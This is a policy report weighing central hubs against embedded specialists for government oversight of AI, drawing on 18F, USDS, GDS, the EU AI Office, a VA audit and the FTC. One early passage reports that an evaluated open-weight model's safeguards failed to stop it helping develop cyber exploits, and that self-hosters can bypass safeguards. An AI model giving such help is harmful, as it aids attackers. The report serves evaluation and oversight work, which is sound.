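# Centralized hub or embedded specialists for government oversight of AI systems

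## What overseeing AI requires and where the experts can sit

Government oversight of AI covers two kinds of work. Governments use AI to draft medical notes, process benefit claims and sort law-enforcement tips, and someone has to check that these systems work and treat people lawfully. Governments also monitor the companies that build the most capable models, because a model that can help an amateur mount a cyberattack is a public concern even if a private company owns it. Both kinds of work need technical staff who can design and run tests and judge whether the results are meaningful. Such people are scarce in public service, so a government has to decide whether to gather them in one central body, spread them through the agencies that use or regulate AI, or do some of each.

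As early as 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) described American AI policy as a patchwork of rules on driverless cars, drones, privacy and research funding, few of which targeted AI explicitly. Brundage and Bryson saw room for improvement in government agencies' competence and in the coordination of their decisions. Agencies that lack competence need their own experts, while a government whose agencies make conflicting decisions needs a central coordinator.

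### Testing models and auditing systems in use

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after its release. Governments mostly evaluate frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, then called CAISI, finished its assessment 22 days later. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about level in cyber skills with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology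 questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison. It may have resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and found it level with Opus 4.6 on the institute's own set of narrow cyber tasks. The agreement is some reassurance about the method. Both teams needed tests they had already run on rival models and staff who understand how models fail, but they didn't need to know anything about a particular hospital or benefits office.

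A deployment audit checks a particular AI system in a particular use against law, policy and its actual results. One example is *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General, the independent watchdog inside the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA runs a large health system and gives its clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another in an internal app and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

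The VA was already piloting a different note-drafting tool, Ambient AI Scribe, and had labelled it "high-impact". Since 2025, this federal label has applied to AI uses whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies must test tools with this label before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The VA had not given the chat tools the label, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors thought the comparison was flawed because a chat tool, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

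They then searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which takes in about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. That could mean that no AI error had put a patient at risk, but it could just as well mean that the errors went undetected, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could tell afterwards which records a chat tool had helped to write.

The inspectors here mostly needed to know how the VA works, including how clinicians write notes, how the department classifies risk, and where it records its mistakes. But a model tester could have filled one gap by measuring the error rate of the VA's own AI tools, which the review does not report. The inspectors relied instead on a published study of AI-written notes, which found hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) at a rate of 1.5 percent, with 44 percent of them serious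 enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The two jobs also differ in scale. A testing centre can follow the handful of companies at the frontier, while auditors of the US government's own AI have to cover a list of uses that grows every year. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number for 2023. Agencies marked 445 of these as high-impact. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. The agencies report these figures themselves, so the true position could be better or worse.

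Both capacities have to outlast the government that built them. A model evaluation means little without comparable results from earlier models, and the VA has until April 2027 to act on its inspectors' findings. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI and requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, a period that includes at least two presidential elections. It also creates a council of agency AI chiefs, which expires after five years unless OMB's director extends it.

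### Three arrangements

A central hub is one body that employs a government's AI specialists and serves or oversees many agencies. An embedded specialist is a technical expert who works for and answers to the agency whose work they support or check. In a mixed arrangement, a central hub keeps shared staff and tools while other specialists work inside agencies.

Whether an expert belongs to a hub or is embedded in an agency depends on who employs the expert and whom the expert answers to. A data scientist whom a hub lends to the tax authority for six months is still hub staff, even if they work there every day. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buying, property and shared services for the US government, warns against such loans in its *AI Guide for Government*. The guide advises agencies to place AI practitioners in the offices that carry out the agency's mission and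 have them report to those offices' leaders. In this mixed arrangement within a single agency, a central resource supplies computing tools, security review, legal help and hiring advice, but does not lend out data scientists.

The terms "central" and "embedded" are often confusing because their meaning depends on scale. The VA's chief AI officer runs a team that serves the whole department. The team looks central to a nurse in a veterans' hospital, but embedded to the White House, because it belongs to the agency whose AI it governs. Here, the terms describe where experts sit in the government as a whole, unless the text names a smaller unit.

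### Where the experts work and who decides

Where AI experts work and who holds the legal power to decide are separate questions, though people who argue about centralising AI oversight often treat them as one. A government can centralise one and not the other, as the European Union has deliberately done.

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the EU and its member states. The AI Office in the European Commission oversees companies that provide general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities apply the rules on AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the regulatory news service MLex. When the Commission set up the AI Office, it specified that the office should not affect the national authorities' powers. Expertise and authority over general-purpose models are both in Brussels, while member states hold the power over everything else but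 can draw on central expertise. The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts selected by the Commission. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes the panel's purpose as centralising expertise to support the AI Office and, at their request, the national authorities. Under the Act, a national authority can also ask the AI Office to investigate a model provider.

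The United States splits the two questions differently, with rules set centrally but the expert and the decision inside the agency. An OMB memo requires every agency to name a chief AI officer, who can waive a safeguard for a particular high-impact system after a written risk assessment and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The memo covers only the government's own AI and leaves officials' existing legal authorities unchanged.

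Among existing bodies, nearly every pairing occurs:

| Body | Where the experts work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, on general-purpose models | Centrally, in the European Commission | The Commission |
| EU scientific panel, advising a national authority | In a central pool | The national authority |
| CAISSI (the current name of CAISI) | Centrally, in the US Commerce Department | Developers, who take part voluntarily; other agencies under their own laws |
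| UK AI Security Institute | Centrally, in a government department | Developers, on their own models; ministers and regulators, on policy and law |
| US chief AI officers | Inside each agency | The agency, under OMB's rules |
| VA inspector general | In an independent office inside the department | The department's leaders, who can accept or reject a recommendation |

An agency can get help from outside experts without giving up its legal authority. The objection that a central team will never understand medicine is a serious one if that team has the final word on a diagnostic tool, but much weaker if the health regulator asks the team for help and then makes its own decision. A small agency that cannot hire a machine-learning engineer has a good reason to want a hub, but no reason to hand over its legal powers. The drawback is that when experts only advise, they can find a problem and the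 agency may still choose not to fix it. The VA agreed with two of its inspector general's three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the third, which asked it to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible.

An office's formal position can also differ from its actual reporting line. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If their account is right, different people now hear the centre's findings first, even though no statute changed and no staff moved.

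### Building, testing and enforcing

The same few bodies come up again and again in arguments about AI expertise in government, and they do very different work.

- 18F was a team inside GSA, which closed it in 2025, that built and repaired software for other federal agencies.
- The US Digital Service (USDS) was a White House unit that sent engineers into agencies to fix important public services.
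- The Government Digital Service (GDS) is the UK's central team for government websites and shared digital tools.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, with a budget of $10 million a year.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models before and after release from inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.
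- Chief AI officers lead the use and governance of AI in each US federal agency; Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* counted at least 57 agencies that had appointed one by July 2024.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

18F, USDS and GDS are central digital services that build things. CAISSI and UK AISI test models. The duties listed in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, include writing guidelines, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, but not blocking or delaying a release. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise describes its role as testing, research and informing policymakers. The EU AI Office and the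 national authorities beside it enforce law. Chief AI officers are harder to place because OMB makes the same person responsible for promoting AI inside an agency and for making sure that the agency manages its risks.

Much of the evidence on central teams comes from those that build digital services, such as GDS and 18F. An agency that asks such a team to repair its website wants the repair, and both sides can see whether the page loads. A model tester examines a product whose maker may hope for a mild verdict, and a test that misses a dangerous ability can look like a success for months. A company can also challenge an enforcer's findings in court. The record of GDS or 18F is therefore decent evidence on whether a government can recruit good engineers into one place and get other agencies to work with them, but weak evidence on whether such a team would stand up to a powerful company.

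The same caution applies to the case for embedding. GSA's advice to make AI staff answerable to the office they serve concerns people who build AI tools. It is sensible for them because it keeps the tools useful, but answering to that office would be much more awkward for a specialist whose job is to tell it to switch a tool off. Evidence on pay, hiring and exposure to budget cuts probably applies better to AI testers, since they work under much the same employment rules as web engineers in the same government.

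Four tests help in choosing between a hub and embedded specialists. The first is the quality of the work, meaning whether staff can find what is wrong with a model, or with a system in use, and explain it to someone with the power to act. The second is capture, in which oversight comes to serve the interests of the company or agency being overseen. Embedded staff risk capture by their own employer, and a hub risks capture by the few companies whose models it needs access to. The third is retention, or whether specialists stay long enough to be worth training, when AI companies pay far more and many government technology jobs have a fixed end date. The fourth is political survival, which is the hardest to judge in advance. The administration that took office in January 2025 revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI but kept the chief AI officers that its predecessor had put in place.

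## The case for a central hub and the record of digital services

People who want a central hub usually start from the shortage of experts. In 2016 Brundage and Bryson pointed out that the US government's AI experts were scattered across many agencies and too few even in total. When drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own, the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA to help investigate the cars' control systems.

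Brundage and Bryson backed a new agency, perhaps a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, that would coordinate policy and gather part of the government's AI expertise. Because many agencies deal with AI, they thought it was inevitable and even desirable for some expertise to remain scattered. Their proposal extended one by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who wanted a robotics commission partly because it would help the government build expertise faster.

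### Two proposals for a central body

In 2023, Sitaraman and Eyre of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator worked out a much more detailed plan. They counted about 400 people, not all of whom knew AI, across USDS, 18F and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that places private-sector technologists in agencies for a year or two. Agencies were also failing to follow existing rules. Stanford researchers found in 2022 that 76 percent of the inventories of AI uses that agencies were supposed to publish were unavailable.

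Under the plan, the president would create a US AI Service inside OMB by executive order. The service would help agencies that want to use AI and regulators that need to understand it. Congress would then create a US Technology Administration, led by a Senate-confirmed official, and move the AI Service, USDS, 18F and the other federal technology teams into it with regular funding.

Sitaraman and Eyre thought that a well-known central hub would not only let agencies share scarce staff but also recruit more easily than a dozen obscure organisations, and that Congress would know whom to question when a project failed. They also wanted agencies to rely less on consultants. The government had built much of HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013, through 60 contracts worth $1.7 billion. Denmark's government admitted after years of outsourcing that it could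 no longer manage its IT systems efficiently, because a few of its vendors' employees held the knowledge. Regulators without their own experts may also have to ask the companies they regulate how the technology works, or ask consultants who are those companies' business partners.

The draft executive order that Sitaraman and Eyre attached leaves decisions with the agencies. Under the order, the AI Service would give regulators neutral technical guidance when asked and would be barred from any other input on regulatory policy. Sitaraman and Eyre conceded that another office might temporarily worsen the fragmentation, which is partly why they also wanted the Technology Administration.

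The public seems to like the idea, though the evidence is thin. In Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can 'Get It Right' on AI*, the Vanderbilt group reported that 77 percent of 1,006 respondents to a poll it had commissioned supported a dedicated team of government technologists to advise agencies and regulators. Support for in-house experts fell to 62 percent after respondents heard the case for outsourcing. The poll compared government experts with private consultants, but it didn't cover whether those experts should work in a hub or inside the agencies.

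The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, went further in 2026. Its *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* calls for a central "Department of Digital" to deliver the president's priorities, set standards and run shared platforms. The department could enforce its standards and would oversee technology purchases. Agencies would have to submit each new public service for assessment and approval before launching it, as UK agencies do.

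FAS wants central vetting of the AI models and products that agencies buy, modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme that clears cloud services for government use. It argues that vetting a product once, to one standard, is more effective and often cheaper than having every agency vet it. This comes closer to oversight than anything in the Vanderbilt plan, whose AI Service would wait for agencies to ask for help. FAS's Department of Digital could tell an agency that its product wasn't good enough to launch.

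### The arithmetic of sharing specialists

Sharing specialists is attractive when each agency needs them only part of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has 24 agencies and each needs eight kinds of AI specialist, such as someone who can test a model's hacking skills and someone who can check a benefits algorithm for bias. Each agency needs each kind only 10 percent of the time. If every agency hires its own, the government pays for 24 × 8 = 192 posts but has only enough work to fill about 19.

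A hub could in principle do the same work with 20 people, but outsiders have to learn an agency's law, data and habits before they are useful. Let *c* be the extra effort this takes per unit of work, so that at *c* = 1 an outsider takes twice as long as an insider. Let *u* be the share of time an agency needs a given speciality. Embedding requires one full post for each speciality in each agency, however small *u* is. The hub needs *u*(1 + *c*) of a post for the same work, so it needs fewer staff when *u*(1 + *c*) is below 1.

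The table shows how many posts the hub needs at two values of *u*, against 192 for embedding.

| Extra effort for an outsider (*c*) | Hub posts if *u* = 10% | Hub posts if *u* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra effort) | 19 | 96 |
| 1 (twice as long) | 38 | 192 |
| 3 (four times as long) | 77 | 384 |
| 9 (ten times as long) | 192 | 960 |

If an agency needs a skill a tenth of the time, using a specialist from the hub costs less than hiring one, unless the hub's specialist takes at least ten times as long as an insider would. If the agency needs the skill half the time, the two options cost the same when the hub's specialist takes twice as long, and the agency should hire its own if the specialist takes longer than that.

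The calculation favors the hub because it assumes that hub staff spend all their time on agencies' work. The GSA Office of Inspector General checked 18F's timesheets, and its *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) reports that staff spent 48 percent of their time on billable work and the rest on internal projects, training, meetings and leave. At that rate, a hub serving our 24 agencies would need 40 posts instead of 19 when *u* is 10 percent, still far fewer than 192. When *u* is 50 percent, it would need 200 posts even if outsiders already knew the agency's business. Embedded specialists also take leave and attend meetings, but those whose skill is needed only half the week can do so in the other half.

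The calculation also assumes that nobody has two of the eight skills. If one person could cover all eight, 24 people could serve the 24 agencies, each busy 80 percent of the time. The hub would then lose its advantage if its staff, as outsiders, needed 25 percent more effort to do the same work. Sharing therefore helps most with narrow skills that one person rarely combines, and much less with the general ability to read a test report and ask a vendor good questions.

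No government would hire 192 specialists to do the work of 19. Most agencies would go without, hire a consultant, or borrow someone, as the Department of Transportation did from NASA. So the hub's real benefit may be that the work gets done at all. Twenty people can serve 24 agencies if requests are spread through the year, but the hub can fail if OMB gives every agency the same deadline.

### 18F and the US Digital Service

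Central digital services are the closest thing to a test of these ideas. The United States created two in 2014, and they worked in opposite ways.

18F was a consultancy inside the government. An agency invited it in, signed an agreement and paid by the hour, at rates from $146 to $205 in the 2016 financial year, depending on staff seniority. A revolving fund at GSA covered 18F's costs in the meantime, and 18F was supposed to repay it from its fees. Hillary Hartley, one of 18F's founders, thought that paying made agencies better partners, saying that clients had "skin in the game" (Frazier, Hartley and colleagues, 2025, *Hillary Hartley and David Eaves on 18F, Its Origin, Legacy, and Lesson*).

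The arrangement also let 18F reuse its work, an advantage that the staffing calculation leaves out. Its staff worked with several agencies at once and kept seeing the same problems. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) reports that they began by writing guides, then built reusable tools, and finally turned some of the tools into infrastructure for the whole government. Rules on security, privacy and accessibility made even a one-page federal website cost $3 million to $5 million or more, so 18F built Federalist, a platform that met the rules from the start, and cut the cost to almost nothing. These figures come from a sympathetic source, since Hartley helped found the team, but the mechanism is plausible and should carry over to AI. A hub that has worked out how to test one agency's note-writing tool can reuse most of the test on the next agency's.

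USDS had White House backing. It was part of OMB, received money directly from Congress, and sent small teams to services in crisis, sometimes uninvited. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *2016 Report to Congress* (2016), it chose projects by three criteria, in order of importance: what would do the most good for the people in greatest need, how cost-effective its help would be, and whether other agencies could reuse the result. Its early projects included HealthCare.gov, immigration, veterans' disability claims and Medicare payments.

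Even with White House backing, USDS needed the cooperation of agencies and their contractors. Mikey Dickerson, who ran USDS, told a House hearing that its teams did best when they were small, had one high-priority project, worked closely with existing contractors and had the support of the agency's leaders, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016).

Most managers whose projects used 18F or the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) were satisfied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed the managers of 32 projects with 18F and 13 with USDS. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) reports that managers were satisfied with 23 of the 18F projects and moderately dissatisfied with three. They were satisfied with nine of the USDS projects, and the other four managers didn't answer.

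It is much harder to say whether 18F and USDS made government work better. GAO found that neither had fully measured its own performance. 18F fixed this over the next four years, with goals, targets and quarterly results. USDS preferred to describe successful projects, and OMB told GAO in 2022 and again in 2024 that it would take no further action on the recommendations. The best evidence on USDS is therefore a small satisfaction survey and a list of projects, some very impressive, with no comparison to what agencies could have done with the same money and their own staff.

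USDS and 18F also coordinated poorly. GAO found in 2021 that they had issued similar guidance on the same subjects without any documented way of coordinating it. Sitaraman and Eyre also cited press reports that poor coordination between the heads of USDS, OMB and GSA had badly delayed a 2018 law on modernising federal websites. They argued from this that the teams should merge. Eaves and Hartley, who knew the teams better, saw having two as a strength, since USDS handled emergencies while 18F joined projects early enough to prevent some. Both views may be right, because a crisis team and a consultancy can do separate work and still need to agree on what they tell agencies.

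### 18F's losses and the trouble with Login.gov

18F did not cover its costs with fees in its early years. The inspector general found that it had lost $31.66 million by June 2016. Its managers had projected $84 million in revenue for that financial year, but it earned less than $28 million in the first three quarters. Its staff had grown from 33 to 201 in two years. One manager wrote in an internal discussion that some of them "don't give rip about the losses". GSA's leaders replied that new ventures often lose money at first and that many other programmes in the same fund also lost money.

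18F managed its agreements as poorly as its forecasts. It signed 202 agreements between June 2014 and April 2016, and in half of them the work period began before everyone had signed. Staff logged hours on 50 projects before the agreements were final. GSA's lawyers had warned 18F at least 22 times not to start work before agreements were final. The head of agreements said that each one took 35 to 65 days to complete and that clients often needed help immediately. GSA's own investigation in 2017 concluded that paying for the work out of the revolving fund was proper, but that the leaders of the division that contained 18F had committed "gross mismanagement".

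Some of this was bad management, and the losses later shrank. In the 2022 financial year, 18F earned $36.2 million against costs of $37.4 million. But weeks of negotiation are part of the fee-for-service model, whereas embedded specialists can help their colleagues without a contract. A hub that lives on fees also has to please the agencies that pay them. That is mostly healthy for repairing websites, but if an AI auditor worked only by invitation and for a fee, the agencies with the worst systems would have the least reason to invite it.

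Login.gov, a single sign-in service for government websites, shows a different danger. It began at 18F and then moved to 18F's parent division at GSA. Building it once for everyone makes sense, and 21 of the 24 largest federal agencies now use it to check people's identities. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) found that 16 of them reported better operations, 11 a better experience for users and seven lower costs. But 12 complained that it didn't meet the federal standard for checking identities, and nine of technical problems.

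GSA officials had told agencies that Login.gov met the second level of the digital identity standard, which requires a physical or biometric comparison, such as matching a person's face to their identity document, but Login.gov had never made that comparison for its customers. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* found that GSA knowingly billed agencies more than $10 million for services, including some that didn't meet the level the agencies were paying for. GSA kept misleading them even after it had stopped trying to comply. The inspectors blamed weak management and a "hands-off culture". By March 2025 Login.gov had finished a pilot of remote identity checks and started offering them to all users.

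This is probably the most useful case for anyone designing a central AI service. A hub's false claim about a shared product affects every customer, while an agency's mistake about its own system mostly affects that agency. The customers had bought the service partly to avoid needing their own identity experts, so they were poorly placed to check what GSA told them. GSA's own lawyers provided the tip that started the investigation. If a central body vets AI products for the whole government, as FAS proposes, somebody outside that body should be able to retest a sample of the products.

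### Britain's stronger centre

Britain gave its central team more power than either American team had. It set up GDS in 2011, and departments needed central approval for large digital and technology spending. GDS also assessed new public services against a common standard before they could launch, and it built shared platforms such as GOV.UK Notify, which sends messages to the public for any service that signs up, and GOV.UK Pay, which takes payments. FAS has this model in mind when it calls for an American department that can refuse to approve a launch.

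The platforms are the clearest success. FAS describes them as an essential foundation for modernising British government, and any team starting a new service can use them instead of building its own. The controls have a more mixed reputation. The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025), prepared for the Treasury, concluded that the processes for funding, managing and tracking digital work were too complex for many projects and for experimental technologies, and that they were delaying decisions and services. Those processes include far more than GDS's own approvals, but AI is an experimental technology, and a central vetting office could easily add to the delays.

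The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) examined the whole public sector after more than a decade of GDS. It put spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year and the digital workforce at nearly 100,000 people. A summary by the health technology news site HTN, also titled *State of digital government review* (2025), highlights unreliable services and a "critically high" cyber risk, and lists five root causes: leadership, structure, measurement, talent and funding. On leadership, the review found that senior officials gained little in pay or promotion from making services reliable.

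Structure is the cause that matters most for the choice between a hub and embedded specialists. The review called fragmentation "a feature of the system". Public bodies are independent and have few ways to buy services from one another, so most build and run their own technology, as Computer Weekly's *Weak supplier management hinders digital government* reported. This is a fair objection to the idea that a central team will naturally bring order. But it doesn't prove that GDS failed, because the review also covered hospitals, schools and councils, which weren't subject to GDS's controls on central departments.

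The Top 75 programme, which ran from 2022 to 2025, is a closer test. A central team, now part of GDS, tried to bring most of the government's 75 most important services up to a defined "great" standard. The programme had most of the power and attention that advocates ask for, along with a short list of priorities. According to PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025), the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that progress was limited and that departments didn't understand well enough what their services cost to run.

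Ministers responded to the 2025 review by centralising more. As they announced in *The State of Digital Government and Blueprint for Modern Digital Government* (2025), they merged GDS with the Central Digital and Data Office, the Incubator for AI and some smaller units under the GDS name. It is too early to judge the merged body by its results. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, liked some of the roadmap that followed, including its work on outdated IT systems, but thought it wasn't clear enough overall. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher, finding in *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) that the government still lacked a detailed, measurable plan.

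### What the practitioners concluded

The best account of what went wrong in the United States comes from people who worked in these teams. The Trump administration closed 18F and turned USDS into its cost-cutting team, DOGE. The Federation of American Scientists and two university groups then invited current and former staff, and the officials, lawyers and procurement specialists who had worked with them, to look back. The Federation's *Introducing Digital Service Retros* describes workshops held online and in Washington in February and March 2026, along with an anonymous survey. More than 100 people took part. The project also drew on the university groups' earlier interviews with nearly 50 former federal staff.

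Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann (2026), in *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*, wrote that the main pattern was "there are no patterns". Participants had joined with very different ideas of the job, and agencies hadn't known what to expect of them. In every session, people complained that there was no strategy. USDS, 18F and OMB's technology office had no shared understanding of what each was for, so they competed for money and staff, and each pursued its own goals.

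They also agreed that good projects hadn't spread. A talented team could deliver a good product and win over a few allies, but the rest of the agency usually went on as before. FAS says this was partly because the teams relied on special exemptions from hiring and purchasing rules that nobody else in the agency could use. To spread the approach, the president's 2016 budget proposed money for digital teams inside 25 agencies. GAO found that only six had signed charters for such teams by the following spring, and nine had no plans to set one up that year, mostly because the money hadn't come.

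The teams' authority was equally fragile because it usually depended on political capital instead of legislation, as Vinton explains in *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*. A team could get things done while it had a powerful official's support, but it rarely had the power to hire and fire or to hold anyone accountable for results.

Some participants questioned the practice of sending in outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sacred Cows* asks whether the government should have built the skills into agencies instead of relying on a "save the day" model for 15 years. It calls a USDS team of two to four people "a gesture" if the aim is to transform an agency. Agency officials had raised a similar complaint years earlier. One executive told FCW (2016), a trade magazine, that the focus on bringing in external people had done "a huge disservice" because it gave existing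 staff the message that they didn't know what they were doing. The USDS and 18F staff at the same discussion objected to that description.

Direct File, a free tool for filing federal taxes and the project that the practitioners praise most, had a product team of 75, most of them government employees, and one person with the power to make day-to-day decisions. USDS helped with prototypes at the start, while officials were still writing the policy. But the team that ran Direct File worked on the tax agency's own service, which looks more like embedding than like a hub. Vinton was one of the project's architects, so her enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. FAS also acknowledges that Direct File worked "and yet it didn't change the IRS".

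The retrospectives have weaknesses as evidence. The participants chose to take part, most had worked in digital teams, and many had just watched the government dismantle those teams. Nobody compared agencies that had help with similar agencies that didn't. But the participants had good reason to defend the model and still criticised it freely, so their criticism is more believable than their praise. AI hardly came up, because most participants regarded it as one more commercial technology.

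### Mandate and core funding

Advocates of a hub reply that the American record shows how a hub performs when it has to ask permission and lacks the funding or powers it needs. 18F had to sell its services, and Eaves and Hartley think this sometimes kept it away from the most critical problems. They recommend some core funding and a formal mandate. USDS had money and political cover, but no power to set rules for agencies. FAS makes the same diagnosis, which is why it criticises the old teams heavily but still wants a stronger centre.

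The reply is persuasive about funding. 18F's worst problems, including its optimistic forecasts and unsigned agreements, came from the need to bring in fees quickly, and a regular budget would have removed most of that pressure. It would not have fixed the problem at Login.gov, where managers misled their customers because nobody was checking them.

The reply is weaker on power, because Britain gave its central team, GDS, authority over departments, and the results seem to have been mixed. That authority seems to have worked best where the centre could build something itself or refuse to let a bad service launch. It worked less well where departments had to change how they ran existing services, as in the Top 75 programme. A central standard can require a department to know what its service costs, but someone inside the department still has to collect the figures. Eaves and Hartley, despite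 their loyalty to 18F, recommend that agencies build their own digital skills instead of gathering the talent in one team. Even FAS, which argues for the strongest centre of any source here, advises agencies to form permanent teams around their main services, with their own technical and programme staff and often lawyers.

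## The case for specialists inside each agency and the record of chief AI officers

Agencies already hold most of the legal powers needed for AI oversight. In 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI, and OMB later gave them a template. Each agency had to list the laws that let it regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected from companies, the regulatory barriers that people had complained about, and any new rules it was considering. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines the plans that agencies had published by November 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had identified 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 existing collections of AI-related information, and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

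A central AI regulator would have to persuade Congress to transfer the relevant powers from HHS, or else work through HHS. A hub that only advised HHS wouldn't need those powers, but its staff would still have to learn the statutes and the data, which can make an outsider cost more than an insider.

The Energy Department published a plan too, with "None" written in every section. Lawrence and colleagues doubted that all the agencies had made a serious attempt to find their powers. They thought HHS did well because it had already been working on an AI strategy, and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had an action plan for AI in medical devices. Legal powers are of little use to an agency if nobody there can tell when they apply to AI. This is a good reason to add specialists to the agencies that hold those powers, rather than leave the agencies as they are.

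### Different risks in different agencies

Subject knowledge matters because similar software can do very different kinds of harm. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives two examples. The VA's REACH VET programme uses health records to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them. Medicare designed its WISeR project to test whether AI can speed up prior authorisation, the check that some treatments must pass before Medicare pays for them. If REACH VET misses a veteran who needs help, that person may not get a call. If WISeR wrongly flags a treatment as suspicious, an elderly patient may wait for care or go without. A good tester from anywhere could measure both error rates, but only someone who knows the programme can judge which errors matter most and what a clinician or claims reviewer will do with a flag.

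The British government took a similar view of AI in the private sector. In 2023 it decided against creating an AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles in their own fields. But a general-purpose model can cause problems in every field at once, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. The argument from subject knowledge is therefore much stronger for overseeing AI in a particular use than for overseeing frontier models.

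Langevin also argues that agencies need freedom to judge the risks of a clinical tool differently from those of a policing tool, but that they don't each need their own procedure for assessing a system or waiving a safeguard. Advocates of embedding should accept this limit, because OMB will find it hard to oversee any of the agencies if their procedures differ as well.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy interviewed federal technology officials, including chief AI officers, and all of them wanted the government to add AI to its existing policies and frameworks instead of starting again. They worried that gaps could open between separate structures. But people who run the existing structures have a reason to favor them, and the interviews were off the record, so this is modest evidence.

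### A technical team inside the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, opened an Office of Technology in February 2023 under its chief technology officer, Stephanie Nguyen. According to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, the commission planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its number of technologists. The office's staff are embedded specialists because they work for the agency whose cases they support.

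The FTC made investigations and lawsuits the top priority of its Office of Technology, and gave the example of analyzing a company's claims about an AI product. Orrick's *FTC launches Office of Technology* (2023), a law firm's summary, adds that the technologists help develop investigative techniques and review data and documents.

An invented example shows why it matters that technologists join a case early. Suppose rejected tenants complain about software that screens rental applications for fraud, which its maker advertises as 95 percent accurate. A lawyer might ask the company to prove the figure, and the company might be able to. A technologist would first ask how common fraud is. If 50 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, software that approves everybody is right 95 percent of the time. So the technologist asks the lawyers to demand the individual test results as well as the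 company's summary.

Suppose the results show that the software caught 20 of the 50 frauds and flagged 20 honest applicants. It was right about the 20 frauds it caught and the 930 honest applicants it approved, so the advertised figure is true. But half of the people it flagged were honest, and it missed most of the fraud. The lawyers then have to work out whether a true figure can still deceive a customer under the law the FTC enforces, and the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. If the company settles, the technologist can help write terms that somebody can check later, such as a duty to report how many honest applicants the software flags.

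A hub could do this arithmetic just as well, but only if the lawyers knew to call it before they demanded documents, because a specialist who arrives later can analyse only what the lawyers thought to request.

It is harder to judge how well the FTC's office works, because most public descriptions of it come from the commission and cover its purposes rather than its results. Its specialists are also in an easier position than those who check their own agency's AI, because their employer wants them to find problems in other organizations' products.

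### Skills that stay in the agency

When an outside team leaves, an agency can lose much of what the team knew. Eaves and Hartley, who want agencies to build their own skills, thought 18F's most lasting effect might be the digital skills it spread through the government. Staff who understand a technology can buy it more sensibly. An agency that could build a system itself also has some leverage over its vendors, even if it usually buys.

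Permanent staff also have to live with the results, and they can obstruct a project they dislike. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* notes that permanent staff can easily wait out technologists who come for only a few years. A specialist whom colleagues expect to stay for the next decade has a better chance of changing how those colleagues work.

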